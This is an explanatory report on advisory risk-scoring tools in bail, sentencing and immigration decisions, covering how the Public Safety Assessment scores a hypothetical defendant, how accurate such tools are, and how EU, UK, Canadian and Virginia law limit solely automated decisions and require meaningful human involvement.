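# Advisory AI in sentencing, bail and immigration decisions: legal limits, warnings, training and human deference

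## The tools and the decisions they inform

Advisory tools in courts and immigration offices are computer programs that give officials information about the people whose cases they decide. The output may be a score, a recommendation or a written summary. It is advisory when an official may consider it but it does not decide the case. In criminal courts the output is usually a risk score, a number or band that estimates how likely a person is, for example, to miss a court date or be arrested again.

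A judge or magistrate decides on bail, which determines whether a defendant is released before trial and on what conditions. A judge also passes sentence, often after reading a probation officer's report that includes a risk score, and a parole board decides whether a prisoner is released early. In immigration, an enforcement officer typically decides whether to detain someone while their case is pending, a consular or visa officer decides on visas, and an asylum officer, caseworker or immigration judge decides on asylum. Immigration tools now include image and language models as well as risk ratings.

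Bail tools are widespread in the United States. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) cites a scan in which about two thirds of the surveyed counties reported using one. Judges have little time to weigh the result, because the initial decision usually takes a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021).

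In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge a printout with three risk scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation of either a signature bond (a signed promise to return, with no payment) or a cash bond (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer added facts about the person's job, family and years in the area, and the prosecutor added details of the arrest or the person's criminal record. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

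### Point scales, COMPAS and machine learning

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that most deployed criminal-justice tools use older statistical methods, which give each of a short list of factors a weight and add up the results. The review identifies only one working tool built with advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the person. Simulations have given mixed results on whether such methods predict crime better than a simple sum. Their advantage may be limited because they gain most from rich data such as images, sound and text, whereas a criminal-justice file usually contains only a few facts about age, record and pending charges.

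COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known commercial tool. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a linear additive model, in which each input raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. COMPAS may therefore be no more complicated than its rivals, but a defendant cannot recalculate the score. COMPAS was at issue in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case that made a written warning compulsory.

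### One score from start to finish

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a bail tool that the philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures built from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. It scores the risk of three outcomes before trial: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full point table, so anyone can check how a case is scored.

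Police arrest a hypothetical 21-year-old for stealing a car while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, which ended in a fine, and missed one court date last year. A dash in the table means the factor does not count towards that outcome.

| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
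| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Violent and aged 20 or younger | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past 2 years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
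| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The last row comes from a conversion table. Three or four points for failure to appear become a scaled score of 4, seven or eight points for a new arrest become a 5, and the violence flag appears only from four points upward. Small facts can move the result. Had the arrest come after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points for a new arrest and a score of 4. Without the pending charge he would have had four points and a score of 3, though his failure-to-appear score would have stayed at 4. (No court may do this sum on paper. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and also forbids merging the three scores into one.)

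Each county or state writes a release conditions matrix to turn the scores into a recommendation. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines the matrix as a local policy that matches scores to conditions. For a hypothetical defendant with scores of 4 and 5, one county's matrix might call for release with a monthly check-in, while another's might call for release with weekly reporting and a curfew. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study of the PSA in New Mexico, note that identical scores may lead to different conditions in different places. San Francisco, for example, raises the supervision level for certain charges above the level based on scores alone.

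Statistics therefore account for only part of the result. The weights appear to come from a regression, a method that estimates how strongly each factor goes with the outcome in past cases, and the estimates were rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier. People chose the outcomes to predict, left out race and gender, and decided how many points should trigger a violence flag. The matrix is entirely policy. The *PSA Scoring App* applies the local matrix and prepares the assessment report, so all of this can reach the judge in one document. A judge who takes the recommendation for a scientific finding is mistaken, because it depends on the county's policy.

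### How often the scores are right

Validation means testing a tool's predictions against real outcomes in the population on which a court uses it. It starts with the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Severson and colleagues carried out a validation with 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. The base rates were 24% for missing court, about 20% for a new arrest or charge, and about 6% for a new violent arrest or charge.

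The invented defendant has a new-arrest score of 5, the second-highest. Of the people with that score, 34% had a new arrest or charge, so about two in three did not. He scored 4 for failure to appear, and 37% of people with that score missed court. These percentages describe groups. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment* explains that a 60% risk estimate, for example, means that 60% of the people with the same score reoffended in the tool's validation study.

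To sort people into high and low risk, someone must choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as high risk. A false positive is a person who scores at or above the threshold but for whom the outcome does not occur. A false negative is a person who scores below it but for whom the outcome does occur. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged as high risk. The New Mexico counts make it possible to calculate this rate at any threshold. This report calculates its figures from the published rates for each score and rounds the numbers of people to the nearest ten.

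| High risk means a new-arrest score of | People flagged | False positives | False positive rate | False negatives | Share of new arrests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5,740 | 4,150 | 47% | 530 | 25% |
| 4 or more | 3,580 | 2,430 | 28% | 970 | 46% |
| 5 or more | 1,640 | 1,030 | 12% | 1,510 | 71% |
| 6 | 770 | 460 | 5% | 1,810 | 85% |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 flags about 540 more people who went on to a new arrest or charge, and some 1,400 more who did not. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a society values liberty against safety, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. The Bureau of Justice Assistance also warns against a threshold that labels far more people high risk than the available resources can manage. The true failure rates among released people may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because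 only 83.4% of the sample is listed as released before trial, even though, according to the study, it excludes defendants who stayed in custody throughout.

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor measure of a tool that predicts rare outcomes. In New Mexico, the violence flag was right in about 85% of cases, but a tool that flagged nobody would have been right in 94% because violent arrests are rare. In Harris County, Texas, 10.2% of people with the flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 3.6% of those without it, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Research*. The flagged group's risk was nearly three times as high, though about nine in ten people in it had no new violent arrest.

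Calibration is how closely a tool's risk estimates match the actual rates. If a tool gives a hundred people a 10% risk of reoffending, about ten of them should reoffend. The PSA gives scores rather than percentages, so a judge has to know the local rate for each score, and this varies. Among people with the top new-arrest score of 6, 53% in New Jersey faced a new charge, while 40% in New Mexico had a new arrest or charge. The two studies counted outcomes slightly differently, which may explain some of the gap.

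Researchers most often report the AUC, or area under the curve. For a random pair of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the reoffender had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new-arrest scale in New Mexico had an AUC of 0.678, so it ranked about 68 of every 100 such pairs correctly. The failure-to-appear scale had an AUC of 0.713, and the violence flag only 0.584.

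Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six bail tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reports AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in 16 independent studies with more than 500 people each, only one of which concerned COMPAS. Although the ranges are similar, the reviewers described the results for the bail tools as "good to excellent" and those for the sentencing tools as "poor to moderate", partly because they followed different conventions. A common benchmark in criminal justice counts any AUC above 0.71 as good, but Fazel and colleagues declined to use such cut-offs because researchers apply them inconsistently.

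The sentencing review is the more sceptical of the two, and its criticisms of the evidence are serious. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fourteen of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias on a checklist that was designed for medical prediction and may be too strict for crime data. Most of the 36 studies in the full review did not report false positives and false negatives, and only two reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. In one of them, the tool's estimates implied almost twice as many reoffenders as the researchers observed.

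An AUC of 0.70 describes how well a tool ranks people by risk, and is of little use in judging one defendant. It does not mean that he has a 70% chance of reoffending or that his score has a 70% chance of being right. A tool can rank people well even if its "high risk" label corresponds to a 30% chance of reoffending in one place and 70% in another, so a judge needs the local rate for the defendant's score. Even then, if a third of people with that score are rearrested, the judge cannot tell from the rate whether he will be one of them. Sometimes a score is nearly useless locally. *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (Policy Research Associates, 2025) found that the failure-to-appear scale there did not distinguish people at higher and lower risk of missing court.

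### Rearrest as a proxy for offending

Courts care about new crimes, but researchers can count only what officials record, so all these figures rely on proxies such as arrests, charges or convictions. The PSA counts any new arrest before trial, including one by citation or summons. The sentencing studies in the review by Fazel and colleagues used different measures, including arrest, charge, conviction and return to prison, which makes their results hard to compare.

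Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because many crimes never reach the police and some people who are arrested have done nothing wrong. The number of arrests also depends on how many officers a district has and where they patrol, so people in a closely policed neighbourhood will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. The tool uses arrests as criminal history when it scores a person, and researchers use them as the outcome when they check the score. A validation study can therefore report good accuracy for a tool whose scores partly reflect where police patrol.

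Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that any assessment drawn from official records will carry some bias, but they argue that a judge without a tool reads the same records, and that a published formula at least shows how much each item counts. As a partial remedy, they recommend that validation studies also use convictions, filed charges or people's own reports. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear. Failure to appear also depends on a human decision, since the PSA counts a missed hearing only if the court issues a warrant or responds in a similar way.

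Better records still could not show whether the people whom judges kept in jail would have returned to court or committed new crimes if released. If judges detain people for reasons missing from the file, such as a threat a witness describes at the hearing, then released people with the same score are a poor guide to how the detained would have behaved.

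## What "advisory" means in law

Suppose the 21-year-old arrested for stealing a car, with scores of 4 and 5, comes before a judge. If the judge reads the police officer's statement, hears the lawyers and decides on bail without seeing the scores or the recommendation, this is an unaided human decision. If the judge also sees the scores and the recommendation but remains free to order something else, the tool's output is advisory. If software applies the county's matrix and sends the release conditions straight to the jail, the decision is solely automated.

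Most of the relevant laws do not define "advisory". They restrict solely automated decisions, and a tool is advisory if its use falls outside that category. It is hard to determine how much a human must do for that to be the case. Under some laws it may be enough that an authorised person made the decision, while others also require that the person had a real chance to reach a different result.

| Law | Decisions covered | Key test | In force |
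|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Immigration and most other non-criminal decisions in the EU | "Solely" automated | Since May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Policing, prosecution, criminal courts and prisons in the EU | "Solely" automated, with an adverse or significant effect | Through national law, due by May 2018 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, section 80 | Both fields in the UK | "Meaningful human involvement" | Since February 2026 |
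| Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Administrative decisions by Canada's federal government, including immigration | Impact level, from I to IV | Since April 2019, revised June 2025 |
| Code of Virginia, § 19.2-11.14 | Criminal justice in Virginia, from bail to parole | "Involvement of a human decision-maker" | Since July 2025 |

### Solely automated decisions in EU law

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. In practice, a government would need such a law to have software alone decide visa applications. Refusing a visa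 or asylum claim plainly has legal effects, so most arguments about immigration tools are about whether the decision was "solely" automated.

The GDPR does not cover the work of police, prosecutors and criminal courts on criminal offences. There the Law Enforcement Directive applies, and its Article 11 obliges each member state to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may authorise such decisions by law if it gives people at least the right to human intervention. The word "adverse" narrows the rule. Software that released every low-scoring defendant without conditions would change their legal position, but hardly for the worse. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or religion. (Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate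 someone, for example to predict behaviour.)

The Article 29 Working Party, then the group of national data protection regulators in the EU, advised that a decision can still be "solely" automated if the human review is only a token gesture. Otherwise an authority could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" each time. Under this guidance, which the group's successor later endorsed, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who needs a supervisor's permission to depart from it, would struggle to meet this standard. The reviewer also needs enough time to consider the file.

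A data protection authority can investigate an immigration office, but it has no power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. A defendant who believes a judge merely endorsed a score would normally have to argue this in the criminal case or on appeal.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A company that supplies risk scores can argue that it makes no decisions because others use the scores. The Court of Justice ruled on this argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its business customers made the actual decisions.

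The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include a calculation with serious consequences. It also pointed to a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have a right to an explanation from the bank, which usually does not know how the score was produced. The scoring company, which does know, would owe her nothing under Article 22. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain on the scoring company.

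The arrangement in *SCHUFA* is similar to a government department or private vendor calculating a score for a court or visa office to use. If visa officers refused almost everyone with a high risk score, a lawyer could argue from *SCHUFA* that the scoring is itself an automated decision and needs its own legal basis. The argument is weaker for judges, because the Court was interpreting the GDPR in a lending case, while the Law Enforcement Directive governs criminal courts. A judge also hears both sides and usually has to give reasons, and so has more to consider than the score.

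The Court set no percentage at which a user begins to draw strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement between user and tool is some evidence that the user does so, but a judge and a tool often work from the same criminal record and may agree without any influence. The better question is whether the decision would have been different if the user had seen a different score, or none. This is a question about deference, meaning a change in the human's decision caused by seeing the output. Answering it takes an experiment or a careful comparison, which few people challenging a single decision will have.

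### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The statute thus covers token reviews, which European regulators had addressed only in guidance. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Matching provisions for police and criminal justice bodies concern decisions with adverse effects. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers may specify by regulation which cases count and which do not.

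The Act also changed the rules for significant decisions that are solely automated. UK law previously prohibited them unless an exception applied. It now permits most of them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision is therefore not automatically unlawful if a caseworker gave it only a token review. Its lawfulness then depends on whether the authority provided the safeguards, which it may well not have done if it believed that a human was deciding. Criminal justice bodies can omit the safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

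Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which include information about health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Asylum claims often rest on such facts, so an asylum office that wanted to rely on solely automated decisions would usually need the applicant's explicit consent or a law that authorises such decisions in the public interest.

### Canada and Virginia

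Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments, including the immigration department, but not the courts. Its definition of an automated decision system covers technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker. The directive therefore applies to advisory tools, and a department must assess a tool's impact before using it.

The assessment places the system at one of four levels. A level I decision has little or no impact on people's rights, health or economic interests, and any impact is brief and reversible. Level II impacts are moderate and probably short-lived. Level III impacts are high and hard to reverse, and level IV impacts are very high and may be permanent. At levels I and II, the system may decide without a person taking part directly. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a person must make the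 final decision.

This has the advantage of being clear before anyone uses the tool, whereas under the European test an authority may learn years later that its reviewers did too little. But the department does its own assessment, and if officials rate an immigration tool at level II, a human no longer has to make the final decision. The requirement also governs who signs the decision more than how hard that person has to think.

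The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* defines such a tool as any machine-based system or algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions. The definition is broad enough to include a simple point scale such as the Public Safety Assessment. The text quoted by the Supreme Court of Virginia requires the judicial officer or other person charged with a decision to make it, and bars any decision made "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The rule covers pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, among other decisions. People may challenge the use of a tool's output in any way that existing law allows.

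An earlier text of the bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2025) would have barred decisions based solely on a tool's recommendation or prediction. A judge who followed the score and ignored everything else would have broken that rule. The enacted version has no such limit, so the same judge could reply that a human was involved. The defence might answer that "involvement" means some independent thought, but the wording does not clearly require it. BillSponsor's tracking page, *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), still summarises the bill as a ban on using a tool as the "sole basis" for a decision, which misstates the enacted law.

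Another draft before the Virginia General Assembly would have required a record of the tool's recommendation and of the decision-maker's reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. This would have made the human's role easier to check. Without such a record, a defendant may find it hard to show that a judge accepted the recommendation without considering it.

### How the EU AI Act treats advisory tools

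The EU's AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on others, which it calls high-risk. These duties include human oversight and training for the staff who use the systems. The European Commission's summary page, *AI Act*, lists predicting crimes by individuals as a banned use without qualification, but the Act's ban is narrower.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It would cover, for example, a police system that marked people as likely burglars based on their age, address and debts when nobody suspected them of anything. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime, if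 that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

Most bail and sentencing tools appear to be permitted. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an arrest or conviction supplies the necessary facts. The Commission's examples of systems that are high-risk rather than prohibited include a reoffending score for young suspects in police custody, a tool that probation officers use for parole reports, and a system that estimates reoffending risk for a criminal court.

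This reading is open to challenge because the exception concerns a person's involvement in a crime, whereas a bail score predicts what the person will do next. The draft is also unclear about criminal records. In one passage the Commission excludes tools based solely on past criminal behaviour from the high-risk category for reoffending, but its examples of that category include a prison tool that may use a prior record to predict reoffending. This matters because many risk scores rely heavily on criminal history.

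#### High-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 6, on law enforcement, includes assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Point 7 covers assessments of people who want to enter or have entered a country, such as whether they pose a security or irregular-migration risk. It also covers tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Point 8 covers tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission counts criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities, and includes probation and parole services in law enforcement. A risk score in a probation officer's report to a sentencing judge therefore falls under point 6.

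The Commission's position is that adding a human decision-maker does not change a tool's purpose, and so cannot take the tool out of the high-risk category. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that in court "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A court that leaves the final decision to a human still has a high-risk system, because human oversight is one of the duties that come with the category.

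Tools that do not materially influence a decision can be exempt, such as those that carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. The human's role can help to show that a task is preparatory. But a tool that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation in a case is too close to the decision to qualify, and a tool that profiles people can never qualify. For example, software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form can be exempt, but the software that calculates the risk cannot. A developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the combined system if its joint output influences a decision.

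Machine-written summaries are harder to classify. In its migration examples, the European Commission allows an exemption for a neutral summary of an asylum interview, unless the system adds things the applicant did not say, judges credibility or connects the statements to the legal criteria. For courts, plain speech-to-text transcription is outside the high-risk category, but a system that also summarises or selects the key arguments may be inside it. The distinction is sensible but difficult to apply, because every summary leaves something out and a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell whether what was omitted would have mattered.

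The Act may not cover some simple tools. The Commission says an engine that only applies fixed rules is not AI, although combining it with AI that supplies the risk indicators can make the whole arrangement high-risk. If a European court adopted a published point table like the one behind the Public Safety Assessment, the table might therefore not count as an AI system. The data protection rules would still apply, since they cover any automated processing of personal data.

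#### The delay and the draft guidelines

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed whether or not the standards are ready. The duties generally do not cover systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly, but a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities.

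The Commission published its interpretation as draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November 2026. Even a final version would not bind the courts. For now, a European court or immigration office can use an advisory risk score without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it must already comply with the Article 5 ban and with data protection law. Classifying a tool as high-risk does not make its use lawful, because another EU or national law may forbid it.

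### Three borderline cases

Courts have not ruled on the following hypothetical cases, so the answers are arguments from the wording of the laws and from *SCHUFA*.

#### The clerk who always agrees

An immigration clerk receives 300 recommendations a day and confirms every one. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that leaves 90 seconds for each.

Under the European regulators' test, this looks like a token review. The agreement rate alone does not prove this, because the cases might all be simple permit renewals that any careful official would approve. It would help to know whether the clerk opens the files, may reject a recommendation without asking a manager, and has enough time for unusual cases. If the answers are no, the decisions are solely automated in substance. In the EU, the office would need a law authorising such decisions. In the UK, it would owe applicants the statutory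 safeguards, with stricter limits if the decisions used sensitive data.

The answer is less certain under Canada's directive. At level III or IV, the office could claim to have followed the rule because the clerk formally made the final decision. It could make the same claim in a Virginia parole case, but only if the law assigned the decision to the clerk. A Virginia judge who left bail decisions to a clerk would break the rule, no matter how carefully the clerk read the files.

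#### The tool that only sorts the queue

A visa office uses software to sort applications into routine and intensive queues, and an officer decides every case. (The UK Home Office has used tools that sort cases.) The office says the tool determines only the order of work.

That is a fair description if the software sorts by the date or type of application and officers treat both queues alike. It is much less convincing if the software predicts who will overstay, officers in the routine queue approve applications after a glance, and officers in the intensive queue look for reasons to refuse. Two applicants with the same documents could then get different results because of the sorting. A lawyer could use *SCHUFA* to argue that the prediction is the real decision, but would need to show that the officers draw strongly on it. A longer wait alone might also be significant, for instance if it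 makes an applicant miss the start of a job.

The European Commission regards a score, flag or rank that sends a named person to stricter checks as high-risk under the AI Act, and does not allow an exemption because the output influences the assessment. Its examples include ranking visa applicants by predicted overstay risk using nationality and similar proxies. Software that assigns files by public, objective criteria can be exempt if it does not assess their content or determine the procedure. Officials therefore need to know what the queue is for, even if they never see a score.

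#### The default that nobody stops

At six o'clock each evening, a court's software issues release conditions for the day's new defendants unless the duty judge objects. One evening the judge is busy with a trial and opens none of the files, and twelve people receive curfews.

No human considered any of the twelve cases, so the decisions were solely automated. A curfew is an adverse legal effect, so Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive would make the system unlawful unless legislation authorised it and provided safeguards. The chance to object does not make the original decisions human, because a right to human intervention is a safeguard for people subject to automated decisions. The arrangement would probably fail in Virginia because the judicial officer must make the decision, and the judge made none.

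The result could be different on another evening if the judge reads all twelve files and lets the conditions stand because they seem right. She has then chosen not to intervene, although the software may record the same thing on both evenings. A court that wanted to prove human involvement would be safer requiring the judge to enter a decision and a short reason before the conditions took effect.

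## Why the law keeps the decision with a human

Lawmakers seldom explain why they require a human to make the decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of these algorithms. He found that policymakers appeal to human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects them.

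These policies reflect an old conflict between rules and discretion. A rule such as "detain everyone with a score of 6" treats like cases alike and makes the result predictable. Discretion lets an official respond to one person's circumstances, but it also lets the official's prejudices affect the decision. The public expects judges and caseworkers to be both consistent and responsive. An advisory tool seems to offer both, because the formula provides consistency and a human considers the circumstances. Five arguments support giving the human the final decision, though some of them justify less than that.

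### Judging the individual

- Premise 1: The state may take away a person's liberty only on grounds that concern that person.
- Premise 2: A risk score describes how often people with similar records missed court or reoffended.
- Conclusion: A score alone cannot justify the decision, so someone must judge the person.

Eric Loomis relied on this argument before the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). A trial judge had refused him probation, partly because the COMPAS tool rated him a high risk. His expert compared the tool to car insurance, which sorts drivers into risk groups. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even without a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score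 would raise a problem of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, but it allowed judges to consider the score alongside other factors.

Judges generalise from groups too. A judge who releases a defendant because he has a job and a new baby is relying on a belief about how people with jobs and babies behave. She is comparing him with defendants she remembers, and nobody has counted how they turned out. Premise 2 is therefore true of every prediction. If it ruled out scores, it would also rule out most bail decisions. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had warned judges in an earlier case to distrust conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the time.

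The best reply is that anyone who predicts must generalise, but a judge can also ask whether a generalisation fits the person in front of her. The 21-year-old car thief's missed hearing adds two points to his failure-to-appear score, whether he forgot the date or was in hospital. A judge can listen to his explanation and discount the points. On this view, a right to individual judgment is a right to have the facts of one's own case heard.

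Some generalisations may be objectionable even when they are accurate. Loomis also complained that COMPAS takes gender into account. Both sides appeared to agree that men reoffend more often on average, and the court accepted the use of gender because it made the scores more accurate. But Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. The US Supreme Court had once relied on equal protection to strike down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support it. Human oversight does little to solve this problem, because a judge who sees a COMPAS score cannot work out what it would have been without gender, so the tool's designer or buyer has to decide whether to include it.

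### Purposes other than risk

- Premise 1: A sentence serves several purposes, usually given as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public.
- Premise 2: A risk score bears on only some of them.
- Premise 3: The purposes can conflict, and no accepted formula resolves every conflict.
- Conclusion: A person must weigh them.

The purposes of sentencing can conflict, for example when the offender is young. Youth raises the score on many risk scales, which supports a longer sentence to protect the public, but many courts also treat it as a reason to blame the offender less, which supports a shorter one.

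The Supreme Court of Wisconsin called risk scores a poor fit for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be. Judges there may not use COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison, but they may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison. These rules are hard to reconcile. If two offenders are both heading for prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the score has also helped to decide that the other goes to prison.

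The argument applies differently outside sentencing. Bail is largely about predicting whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, so a risk score covers more of the question than it does in sentencing. In an asylum case, a risk score may be relevant to whether the applicant should be detained while she waits, but her chance of absconding has no bearing on whether she would face persecution at home.

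A legislature could try to weigh the purposes of sentencing in advance by putting them into a formula. Sentencing guidelines in some jurisdictions already give a range based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, and a legislature could add risk. But no legislature can foresee every combination of facts, which is one reason guidelines give ranges and allow departures. Green distinguishes decisions under fixed rules, which software may be able to make, from decisions under open standards such as proportionality, which need human judgment. How far sentencing should follow fixed rules is a political choice. The argument that sentencing has several purposes shows that a risk tool should not pass sentence, but it does not rule out a broader formula.

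It also assumes the human will balance the purposes. Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. If judges do the same in court, leaving the decision to them protects the other purposes less than it seems to.

### Facts outside the formula

- Premise 1: A tool uses a fixed list of facts.
- Premise 2: Some cases turn on facts that are not on the list.
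- Premise 3: A human who knows those facts will use them to reach a better decision than the tool's recommendation.
- Conclusion: A human must be free to depart from the recommendation.

Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the assessment does not consider. The company behind COMPAS also tells agencies to encourage staff to override the score where appropriate. The 10% figure is not evidence that staff will be right when they disagree.

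Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third. But humans also respond to irrelevant facts, such as an accent, a cheap suit or a sullen manner, and the discretion that lets a judge make allowances for a hospital stay also lets the judge punish a defendant for these. Green cites studies in which judges overrode risk assessments in punitive and racially biased ways.

Green also points to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An agency typically adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one. If a tool leaves out facts that matter, he thinks the agency should add them or stop using the tool.

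But some facts are too rare to include in the formula. If only three defendants in a data set had suffered a stroke since their last offence, nobody could calculate a reliable weight for strokes. The human only has to recognise the few cases in which a fact outside the formula outweighs everything in it, even if the tool predicts better overall. An agency could let officials depart from the recommendation only for such facts and require a written reason. This would make prejudice easier to spot, although a biased official can usually think of a respectable reason. Even this narrower argument fails if the departures turn out to be worse than the recommendations.

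### The right to contest the grounds

- Premise 1: A person whom the state detains, punishes or expels must be able to challenge the grounds.
- Premise 2: A challenge requires grounds that the person can examine and someone with the power to change the result.
- Premise 3: A score on its own provides neither.
- Conclusion: A human must give reasons and hear the challenge.

In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court found that a judge had denied a defendant due process by imposing a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. Loomis compared his case to Gardner's because the developer of COMPAS treats the tool's weights as a trade secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the comparison because Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which listed 12 previous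 arrests. He could also use other information to argue that the scores were wrong.

That let him correct a false entry, but not argue that the formula gave too much weight to a true one. A defendant scored on the Public Safety Assessment can make that argument because its point table is public. Neither defendant can show by himself that a tool predicts badly for people like him, because that takes data on hundreds or thousands of cases.

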